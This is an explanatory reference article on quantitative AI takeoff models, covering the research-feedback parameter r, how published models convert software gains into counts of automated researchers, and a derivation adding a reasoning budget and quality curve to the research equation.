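# How takeoff models can count researcher quality bought with inference compute

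## What is a takeoff model, and what does its feedback parameter measure?

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do much or all of the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The economists and AI researchers who build takeoff models today do not treat this outcome as certain. They use an equation from the economics of innovation to work out when the process would speed up and when it would peter out.

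Part of the process has already begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. People still direct that work. Most takeoff models start later, when AI systems can do all of it.

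### The loop

Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Modellers usually assume a constant stock of computer chips and let only the software improve. Software here means everything other than the chips: model designs, training methods, data, and the tools that surround a trained model. A company can use better software in its own research almost at once, whereas getting better chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

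An efficiency improvement cuts the computing power that a known task requires. A capability improvement produces a system that can do things earlier systems could not, or do the same things better. The two overlap, because a developer who learns to train models with less computing power can use what they save to train a larger and more capable one.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains a toy version of the loop with efficiency improvements only. A fixed stock of chips runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months to write them. If the one after that needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer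 than the last, even though the workforce keeps doubling. If instead the second doubling needs only three papers, and each later one needs 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. In the toy model, their total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are.

Both versions have diminishing returns, since each doubling takes more papers than the last. They differ in whether the number of papers needed grows faster or slower than the workforce.

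### Training, experiments and inference

AI developers use computing power, or compute, in several ways that a takeoff model has to distinguish. Training compute is used to produce an AI model by adjusting its internal parameters over a very large body of data. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, mostly by training and evaluating trial models to see which changes help. Inference compute, also called runtime compute, is used to run an existing model, either for customers or for the company's own research.

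Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, take a smaller share of research and development compute spending than many people suppose. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024 and that 9.6% of it went to final runs. Their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclose their spending in stock-market filings, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. It is even less clear how much developers spend on experiments and how much on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list that split among the biggest unknowns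 in the subject.

An automated researcher is a running copy of a trained model, so it uses inference compute. The number of copies depends on how many chips there are and how much compute each copy uses. A language model generates text in tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. Each token takes computation to generate, so a copy that generates more tokens on a problem uses more inference compute.

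A reasoning model generates intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes this text as an internal chain of thought that breaks the problem down step by step. Users can often choose how much of it to pay for. The highest effort setting in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* is "xhigh", which the company recommends for deep research and very long tasks, and only when the user's own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra time and cost.

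The same model on the same chips can work on many problems briefly or fewer problems at length. Forethought raises the possibility that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people.

### The research equation

In the central equation of most takeoff models, the speed at which software improves depends on how much research effort goes in and how far the software has already come. Two things slow progress. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many of them may produce less than twice the progress. They also find the easy ideas first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from language models. Developers gained a good deal by removing duplicated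 text from their web data and by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, but they can't make either discovery again.

The economist Charles Jones put this into an equation in 1995, and Chan and colleagues write it in this form:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the software level, meaning how much AI a fixed stock of chips yields, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly progress responds to more researchers working at the same time, and β (beta) sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Researchers measure A in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. As a simple yardstick, they use the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut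 that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Others measure the compute needed to run a model.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ × A^(−β)

With β equal to 1 and an unchanging workforce, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise in step with A^β. One doubling of research labour therefore pays for λ/β doublings of software, and this ratio is the feedback parameter:

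r = λ/β

The usual definition of r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, the total to date, doubles. The two definitions agree whenever effort grows at a steady rate, because the cumulative total then grows at the same rate. The definition applies to human researchers as well as machines, so economists can estimate r from the record of human research.

AI enters when the researchers are themselves software. With AI doing all the research on a constant stock of chips, E depends on A, and Chan and colleagues take it to be proportional: E = kA, for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives

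(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β determines whether progress accelerates. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

When r is below 1, that multiplier is above 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. The slowing version of the toy model, where every doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, has an r of about 0.63. Progress can still be fast for a while. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, Forethought calculates that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give roughly a thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year.

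When the feedback parameter is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time and software grows exponentially. Economists call this a knife-edge because the slightest change in λ or β makes growth speed up or slow down.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation, taken literally, implies that A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the accelerating toy model, which has an r of about 1.7, this happens at eight months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on the subject believes this will happen in reality. Such an equation can fit a long stretch of growth well and fail near its end, just as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

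The parameter r determines whether research progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. Since λ − β equals β(r − 1), two research fields with the same r can accelerate at quite different rates if their β differs.

### A worked example: ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation. They average the central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 for three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and hence an r of about 1.39. The exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold rise in the growth rate needs log₂(10)/0.39, about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. For the first doubling they assume 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through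 software improvements alone. The nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software would stand at about 500 times its starting level, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

In Jones's equation, as Ord and Tadepalli both present it, λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 instead implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. If r stays at 1.39 but λ drops to 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. Each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months. This variation is an illustration, not a published estimate.

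The starting point errs in the other direction. The 4.5 months reflect today's pace, with human researchers still in charge, while full automation might bring a far larger workforce from the first day. Forethought roughly estimates that the doubling time at that point would be a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the same sum would come to less than four months.

Chan and colleagues leave limits on compute and data out of their calculation for simplicity, and either could change the answer. Software researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that compute cannot grow if the stock of chips does not. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion. Chan and colleagues also expect the supply of internet text to fall behind what developers need after 2028, even if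 progress does not speed up. However, developers now train on synthetic data and on tasks that a computer can check.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous. In the worked example, the third doubling already takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks, but a frontier training run can last three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model after its main training, and training that needs less compute also takes less time. Ord shows that growth towards infinity would require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. Chan and colleagues also note that r must at some point fall from 1.39 to below 1, as software approaches computational and physical limits.

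### Notation

Notation varies from paper to paper. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the final equation, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. In the worked example both come to 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, state the condition for an explosion as a sum that must exceed 1, and mention in a footnote that other authors write it as a fraction.

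The meaning of C also differs between papers. It stands for compute in Ord's paper and for capability in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who use E for experiment compute. Here, E is effective research labour, C is capability and K is inference compute.

### The assumption that closes the loop

E = kA is the assumption that research labour (E) grows in proportion to the level of software (A). It is easiest to defend when A measures inference efficiency, because halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher of a given ability lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Ord points out that a model of this kind describes a growing number of workers whose ability stays the same, which he calls a "labour explosion".

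When A measures training efficiency, a rise in A makes the system more capable but doesn't add copies. E = kA then holds only if the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Yet existing estimates of r for AI research, including those behind the 17 months, use training efficiency.

Tadepalli objects to representing research labour as a single quantity, E. If it were one number, some large enough group of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and most people who have worked in a laboratory would probably agree.

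E = kA leaves out a choice about how to use inference compute. With a given model and stock of chips, a developer can run many copies that reason briefly, or fewer copies that reason for longer and perhaps do better work. The total research labour may depend on this choice. The labour gained from better software may depend on it too, because the developer can use the improvement to run more researchers or better ones.

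## How do current models turn better AI into more researchers?

Most takeoff modellers make this choice in advance by treating every gain in software as if it put more researchers to work, and giving each researcher a fixed allowance of inference compute. They differ mainly in how they write this down and in whether they also try to count gains in ability.

### Labour in proportion to software

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate the period after a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. They write L for labour and S for software. With the symbols used here, their labour equation is

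E = dA

which is E = kA with another letter for the constant. Labour then combines with experiment compute, X, which they hold fixed:

R = (bE)^α × (cX)^(1−α)

The research input R takes the place of E in Jones's equation, so software improves at the rate dA/dt = a × R^λ × A^(1−β). The letters a, b and c are scaling constants. The exponent α, which is set to one half, determines how much progress depends on labour rather than experiments.

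The constant d stands for two quantities that do not appear in the equation, the total inference compute and how much of it each researcher uses. Together they determine how many researchers a given level of software supports. One constant can cover both as long as neither changes. If a company let each researcher reason for twice as long, d would change, but the simulation has no variable for that decision.

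To estimate the starting point of its simulation, Forethought supposes that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour, but the extra speed contributes more than the extra researchers. Thirty times as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so with λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5 they speed up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication and speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together they give a factor of about 15, one of several estimates behind the median of 8 that Forethought uses.

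Once the simulation is running, every further gain enters through E = dA, with the same exponent as additional researchers. Forethought converts gains in speed and ability into a number of extra copies before counting them.

### Compute multiplied by efficiency

Davidson and Houlden later worked with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek on a broader model, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). Ord sets out its labour equation, which in the notation used here is

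E = K × A

Labour is the compute that runs the researchers, multiplied by how efficiently they use it. The AI does research as well as a person, and A measures only its computational efficiency. The equation is again E = kA, with the stock of inference compute in place of the constant k. A larger stock of chips therefore raises the pace at once but does not affect whether it then accelerates.

Ord finds this approach attractive because it avoids the very difficult problem of measuring intelligence. He traces it to much earlier work by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, who applied it to hardware. In Solomonoff's 1985 version, AIs do the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes these AI researchers think twice as fast, without making them more able, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second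 takes one, the third takes six months, and all the rest happen within the following six months.

### Twenty-five times as many researchers each year

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a broader measure, "AI research effort", in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They define it as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution as all the AI systems running at a given time. To estimate its growth, they multiply training compute, algorithmic efficiency in training, and inference compute.

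Their figures date from early 2025. The compute in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Effective training compute, their term for the two combined, therefore grew more than tenfold a year. As a baseline, they assume that developers use all of this gain to reduce the compute needed to run models of unchanged ability, so that the same chips can run ten times as many each year. Inference compute also grew about 2.5-fold a year, so the "AI population" grows 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

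The weakest step is the inference that more efficient training makes models more efficient to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and by early 2025 a model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper, and the studies they cite disagree. A study of a simple board game found that ten times as much training cut the compute needed to run the model about 15-fold. A study of language models implies that halving the compute needed to run a model takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. At that rate, a tenfold gain would support only about three times as many copies, and the population would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold. The 8-fold figure is an illustration, not a published estimate.

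MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the baseline leaves out quality. They assume that extra inference compute runs more instances of a model with the same compute per instance, and they think this underestimates the growth of research effort. A developer could instead run fewer but smarter models, or double the time each automated researcher spends reasoning, and would presumably do whatever was most productive.

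Part of their evidence is that people who use AI for practical work tend to choose models close to the frontier, although much cheaper ones are available. They add that human researchers differ little in brain size and schooling, yet the best in some fields can produce hundreds of times as much as their colleagues. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat "the world" in a game where four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. This is weak evidence because it is only one game, and choosing a chess move involves little work that a crowd can divide up. The differences between researchers are more persuasive, although they are measured largely by citations, which also depend on reputation.

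### How many researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce that a single company could sustain. They follow a method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a study by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The method divides the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's working day. OpenAI has enough inference compute for roughly 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks for comparing models with human experts, models generate an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The workforce is therefore

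10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or about 20 million researchers. Epoch AI arrived at 7 million digital workers, and counted only tasks that AI can already do. It divided by the number of tokens that a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing, whereas Chan and colleagues use the number that a model generates.

The 20 million figure requires OpenAI to use all of its inference compute for research and none for customers. It also assumes, as Chan and colleagues state, that expert-level systems take about as much compute to run as today's systems.

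The number of tokens per researcher-day is in effect a reasoning budget. Chan and colleagues set it at 5 × 10^5 in their main estimate and allow for an error of about ten times in either direction. At 5 × 10^4 tokens the workforce is 2 × 10^8, and at 5 × 10^6 it is 2 × 10^6. They present this range as uncertainty, but a developer could also choose a point within it by setting the same model to reason for a shorter or longer time. The calculation doesn't include any improvement in the work from longer reasoning, so two million researchers who reason for longer always count as a tenth of twenty million who reason for less time.

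A developer could use far more inference compute for each automated researcher. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. To shrink an automated workforce from 20 million to 2,000, a developer would have to use 5 billion tokens per researcher-day, ten thousand times the RE-Bench average. No published source makes this comparison. Because many of the 20 million would duplicate each other's work, the developer would have good reason to give up a large share of them if longer reasoning improved what the others produced.

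Chan and colleagues also expect the AI workforce to grow. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, the number of researchers would increase 100-fold over months or years, with each as good as before. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The timing is vague because the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall.

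### Equivalent copies

Forethought counts quality by converting it into copies. In the simplest case, software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI system. But better software can also make each copy faster or more capable. If a gain in capability speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, Forethought counts it as one doubling of software. Forethought roughly guesses that a doubling of training efficiency, used to train a more capable model, is worth two doublings of copies, which raises its estimate of r. It acknowledges that this conversion is speculative.

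The less an additional copy achieves, the more copies a given gain in capability is worth. In Forethought's central case, multiplying the number of copies by some factor multiplies the pace of software progress by that factor to the power of 0.3. Ten times as many copies therefore only double the pace, so a gain in capability that doubles the pace counts as ten times as many copies. Forethought considers exponents from 0.15 to 0.6. The same gain counts as about 100 times as many copies at 0.15 and about three times as many at 0.6. Forethought does not publish these multiples, but they follow from its definition.

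The conversion fails if no number of copies can do the work of a better researcher, which is Tadepalli's point about first-year students and Alec Radford. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius. Hiring more of them does not help if an idea is beyond them all. An AI system that had read and understood the whole internet might make connections that no group of people could. It might also find many easy ideas in a field where people had already found the ones that were easy for them. The record of human research, which modellers use to estimate how quickly ideas run out, would then be a poor guide to the system's progress.

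The conversion can avoid part of this objection by comparing researchers who are close in ability. The modeller only has to estimate how many average researchers equal one who is slightly better, which is much easier than estimating how many equal a genius. Suppose one step up in ability is worth tripling the number of researchers, and tripling them makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The modeller then assumes that every further step of the same size also multiplies the pace by 1.5. After six steps, progress is about 11 times as fast, and the model counts 3^6, or 729, copies for each original researcher.

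In reality, 729 average researchers might come nowhere near that pace. The model still gives the right answer if each step up in ability keeps multiplying the pace by 1.5. The model also assumes that additional copies keep helping at the same rate, however many there are. This would be very unrealistic for literal copies, but most of the copies in the calculation stand for ability, so the two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out.

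The weak point in these models is the assumption that each step up in quality has the same value. Modellers have to estimate that value from differences between human researchers, or from small experiments, and then apply it to systems better than any human, for which nobody has data. The value might rise in that range, because the first researcher able to understand a problem can make discoveries that no one else can. It might fall if progress has to wait for experiments that better reasoning can't replace.

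### Copies, speed and ability

A developer could also divide a software gain among several uses. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests dividing each tenfold increase in effective compute into three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals. A system as good as the 1,000th best software engineer would become as good as the 50th best. Greenblatt thinks the improvement is about the same from any starting rank, at least within roughly the top quarter of people.

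Forethought cites his estimate for a millionfold gain, or six of these tenfold steps. That gain might give about 1,000 times as many copies, which would be significantly more capable and think four times as fast. A company that started with 30,000 automated researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. These systems would surpass the best human expert in ability by about three times as much as the best expert surpasses a median one.

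Under E = K × A, a millionfold gain in efficiency means a million times as much labour. In Greenblatt's split, the amount of work rises 4,000-fold (1,000 × 4), and the remaining factor of 250 goes into ability. The two methods agree only if the more capable researchers' work is worth 250 times as much. If it is worth more, a model that counts only copies underestimates the gain. This comparison is again an illustration, and it assumes the company could have turned the entire gain into copies.

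Greenblatt calls his split speculative and accepts that a better one may exist. His measure of ability also has an upper limit, because two steps up from 1,000th place lead to second or third place, and a third step leaves no human professionals to compare with.

### What should the software level measure?

Ord objects that a model in which only efficiency improves describes an "efficiency explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound on what might happen, because at every point the AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, and the best path would presumably combine both.

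The argument is reasonable, because an additional option can't slow down a company that chooses well. However, it works only if the modeller uses a value of r for inference efficiency. The existing estimates come from training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research effort has similar returns for inference efficiency. If inference efficiency is harder to improve, a model that uses the training value of r could overestimate the growth in copies, and its result would then no longer be a lower bound.

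Modellers have good reasons to prefer efficiency. Ord points out that researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, and that even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still need a scale for how far apart the systems are. In his example, the progress of chess programs looks roughly steady when measured by Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential when measured by the best program's odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Counting equivalent copies provides a scale by measuring ability through its effect on the pace of research, but that scale depends on how useful an additional copy is.

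Measures based on compute may also miss some abilities altogether. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods succeed where there is no clear way to rate the results. Choosing a research direction is probably one of these problems, since a direction's value may take months to become clear. Cunningham and colleagues leave this ability out of their model and list "research taste and vision" among the things still to add.

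Chan and colleagues think that A should in principle cover both efficiency and capability. They are frustrated that nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other, or even how to weigh different kinds of efficiency gain. They want a measure that combines training and inference efficiency with appropriate weights, but they do not propose one.

Tadepalli separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency works like population growth among automated researchers. Both capability and efficiency can be compared with observable growth rates, which is an advantage of this approach. But once AI can do every research task, capability can't rise any further, and an improvement in the quality of the work can count only as more research per unit of compute. If a developer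 doubles each automated researcher's reasoning time, the compute per task also doubles, and efficiency falls unless the work becomes at least twice as valuable.

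## How can a reasoning budget be written into the research equation?

Longer reasoning leaves compute for fewer copies of an AI researcher. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much better the work becomes and how much the additional copies would have contributed. An equation must include both quantities to answer this, and none of the models described so far does. The derivation below is original to this reference, though most of its parts come from published models.

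### Counting the copies

Let A be inference efficiency, here the amount of research work that one unit of inference compute (K) supports when each researcher reasons for some standard length of time. The reasoning budget b is the compute that goes into each unit of work, relative to that standard. At b = 2, the researchers use twice the standard amount of compute on everything they do. The number of copies is then

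N = K × A / b

Here N counts researchers by how much work they complete, so a researcher that takes twice as long on every problem counts as half a copy.

Whitfill and Wu use almost the same expression in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They suppose that an AI can fully replace human AI researchers and that each copy takes compute c to run. The number of copies is then K × A / c. They treat c as a property of the AI system, whereas the developer can choose b.

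In the estimate by Chan and colleagues, b = 1 corresponds to a workforce of 20 million, and b = 10 would reduce it to 2 million.

### Adding quality

The quality curve q(b) gives the quality of each unit of research work at b times the standard budget, relative to the same work at the standard budget, so q(1) = 1. If q(4) = 1.5, a fourfold budget makes each unit of work one and a half times as good. The work might improve because the researcher thinks longer before committing to an experiment, or because it makes several attempts and keeps the best one.

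Copies and quality together make up the research input, which takes the place of E^λ in Jones's equation:

research input = N^λ × q(b)^μ

dA/dt = N^λ × q(b)^μ × A^(1−β)

The exponent μ (mu) sets how strongly progress responds to quality. If μ is 1, doubling the quality of all research work doubles the speed of progress.

Quality gets its own exponent because λ is usually below 1 to account for duplicated work, which increases with the number of researchers. If a training run fails and five copies independently work out the same explanation, four of them have added nothing. A single copy that thinks harder and finds an explanation the five would have missed has duplicated nobody's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) also treats making AI researchers more intelligent and adding more of them as separate routes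 to faster progress. The limits on parallel work it examines apply to the number of researchers.

The nearest published equivalent to q(b) is in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who write the effective number of AI researchers as K × C^γ. C is the model's capability, and γ (gamma) is how much a rise in capability is worth compared with more inference compute. In this expression, quality depends on which model the developer runs and not on how long the model reasons, so there is no budget to choose.

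Quality has no natural unit, so a modeller can set μ to 1 without changing the forecasts, which amounts to measuring quality by its effect on the speed of progress. If one modeller's quality scale doubles wherever another's quadruples, the second needs a μ half as large to get the same forecasts. Tadepalli makes a similar point about the level of technology, whose elasticities can be estimated only up to a common scale.

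### When a larger budget pays

Putting K × A / b in place of N gives

dA/dt = (K × A)^λ × [q(b)^μ / b^λ] × A^(1−β)

The budget appears only inside the square brackets, so the developer's best budget is the one that makes the bracket as large as possible.

Suppose the developer raises b by 1%. The number of copies falls by about 1%, which costs λ% of the research input. Quality rises by ε%, where ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of q, the percentage change in quality that a 1% larger budget causes. That adds μ × ε% to the research input. A larger budget therefore pays only while

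μ × ε > λ

and the best budget is where the two sides are equal, if there is such a point.

With λ = 0.6 and μ = 1, a larger reasoning budget is worthwhile only if quality rises by more than 0.6% for every 1% of extra compute, so doubling the budget has to make the work at least 1.52 times as good (2^0.6). The required improvement is smaller when λ is lower, because giving up copies then loses less research output. At the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use in their worked example, doubling the budget would have to make the work 2.6 times as good. At Forethought's central exponent of 0.3 for additional copies, which also allows for the experiments that research needs, 1.23 times would be enough.

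The result also depends on where quality sits in the equation. Many modellers would find it natural to write effective research labour as copies times quality, E = N × q(b), and then raise the whole of E to the power λ as usual. The bracket becomes (q(b) / b)^λ. A 1% larger budget now adds λ × ε% and costs λ%, and λ cancels from the two sides. The larger budget pays only while

ε > 1

so that doubling the compute has to more than double the quality of the work.

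Few quality curves are likely to meet that condition for long, because the first minutes of thought about a problem usually achieve more than later ones. A modeller who puts quality inside E has therefore almost decided in advance that spare compute should go to more copies, which most takeoff modellers already assume. In this version, how much the copies duplicate each other's work doesn't affect that choice, because the same penalty applies to quality.

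The right version depends on how longer reasoning helps a researcher. If it mainly prevents mistakes, so that fewer experiments have to be rerun, better work is equivalent to more work and quality belongs inside E. If it leads to research directions that the other copies would not have considered, giving quality its own exponent is more accurate. Real research probably gains in both ways, and no published estimate separates the two effects.

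A developer's own behaviour could provide some evidence. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the standard result that, when a firm minimises its costs, the elasticity of output with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending. Similarly, if a developer has set the reasoning budget for its research systems well, μ × ε must equal λ at that setting, so an outsider who knew λ could work out how much further reasoning would help. If the developer has chosen badly, its setting shows only what its managers believe. Outsiders can't use this method for now because developers do not publish how much they spend on inference for research.

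### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Research quality can rise in two ways that look alike from outside. The developer can spend more compute on each task with the same model, which moves along the curve relating quality to compute, or better software can shift that curve, so that the same compute budget produces better work.

Only a shift in the curve counts as software progress. Forethought's definition of software includes inference-time techniques, such as those behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and discovering how to train a model to reason well did shift the curve. A user who switches that model from a low effort setting to a high one only moves along the curve. The user could have made the same switch a day earlier, and the higher setting uses compute that could have run other copies of the model.

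Counting extra inference compute as better software makes software progress look faster than it is. A new model may score higher on a research benchmark partly because it generates three times as many tokens per problem, and comparing models at their highest effort settings would attribute the whole gain to software. A fair comparison holds compute per problem constant.

For the feedback loop, the distinction comes down to whether the bracket changes as software improves. If the curve stays where it is and the best budget b is a fixed number, then q(b)^μ / b^λ is a constant. It scales the speed of progress up or down, as K does, and the growth rate of software is

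(1/A) × dA/dt = constant × A^(λ−β)

The exponent on A is λ − β, exactly as it was without a budget, so r is still λ/β.

Extra inference compute has the same kind of one-off effect. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. In an equation where AI does all the research and λ is 0.6, a 100-fold rise in K multiplies the speed of progress by 100^0.6, or about 16. People still did much of OpenAI's research, so the real effect was surely far smaller.

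If better software also shifts the curve, the result is different. Suppose a level of software A multiplies the quality of work at every budget by A^s, where s is some positive number. The research input then contains A^λ from the copies and A^(μs) from their quality, and the feedback parameter becomes

r = (λ + μs) / β

Chan and colleagues similarly argue, without a formula, that r could be higher than existing estimates suggest if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius.

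### Four quality curves

Worked examples show how much depends on the shape of the curve. They use λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and μ = 1, which gives r = 1.2 when software adds only copies. Forethought's median estimate of r is also 1.2, but it uses an additional exponent for experiments and a β of 0.25. The curves in the examples are illustrative, chosen for their shape. Researchers have measured some real curves, though on tasks much simpler than AI research.

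If the quality curve is shallow, such as q = b^0.3, its elasticity is 0.3 at every budget. This is below λ, so a larger budget always slows progress, and doubling b would slow it by 19% (2^(0.3−0.6) = 0.81). The developer therefore gives each researcher the smallest budget that lets it do the work, and uses all its chips and every software gain to run more copies. Counting only copies then gives the correct feedback parameter, 1.2.

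With q = b^0.8, the elasticity is above λ at every budget, and the answer reverses. Each doubling of the budget speeds up progress by 15%, however large the budget already is, so the developer should run as few researchers as possible and give each one as much compute as possible. When software improves, the number of researchers stays the same and each one's budget grows in proportion to A. The research input therefore grows as A^0.8, and r rises to 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. This happens even though the curve has not shifted, because the developer keeps moving along it and the elasticity never falls.

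That is hard to believe of any real system, because it implies that OpenAI would use all its 10^13 tokens a day on a single researcher. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one chain of reasoning would need more than 3,000 years to generate that many tokens, so nearly all of the compute would have to go into parallel attempts at the same work. The curve could still be this steep over a limited range. If q followed b^0.8 up to a hundredfold budget and then went flat, the developer would move to b = 100 and run 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million. Progress would be about 2.5 times as fast (100^0.2). After that, each gain in software would add copies again, and r would return to 1.2. Only a developer with too little compute to reach b = 100 would have the higher value of r, and only until it got there.

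A curve with steadily diminishing returns lies between these extremes. Let q = 1 + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so that every doubling of the budget adds about 0.69 to quality. The elasticity is 1 / (1 + ln b). It starts at 1 when b = 1 and falls as the budget grows. Setting it equal to λ gives

1 + ln b = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

so ln b is about 0.67 and the best budget is about 1.95. At that budget each unit of work is 1.67 times as good, and the developer runs 51% as many copies, which multiplies the research input by 0.51^0.6, or 0.67. The product is 1.12, and progress is about 12% faster than at the standard budget. Neither A nor K appears in the condition for the best budget, so it remains 1.95 as software improves or the developer buys more chips. All further gains go into copies, and r remains 1.2.

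If better software also raises quality by a factor of A^0.3 at any budget, then q = (1 + ln b) × A^0.3. The best budget is still about 1.95 and the immediate gain is still 12%. But each doubling of A now doubles the number of copies and makes their work 1.23 times as good, so r is (0.6 + 0.3) / 0.5, or 1.8.

| Quality curve | Best budget | Immediate gain in speed | r | Ten doublings of software, if the first takes a month |
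|---|---|---|---|---|
| b^0.3 | smallest possible | none | 1.2 | 7.5 months |
| b^0.8 | largest possible | limited only by the chips | 1.6 | 4.7 months |
| 1 + ln b | about 1.95 | 12% | 1.2 | 7.5 months |
| (1 + ln b) × A^0.3 | about 1.95 | 12% | 1.8 | 3.9 months |

The last column gives every curve the same first doubling to isolate the effect of acceleration. If the immediate 12% gain shortens that first doubling, the logarithmic curve takes 6.7 months instead of 7.5. Even a modest shift in the curve therefore matters much more than a well-chosen budget.

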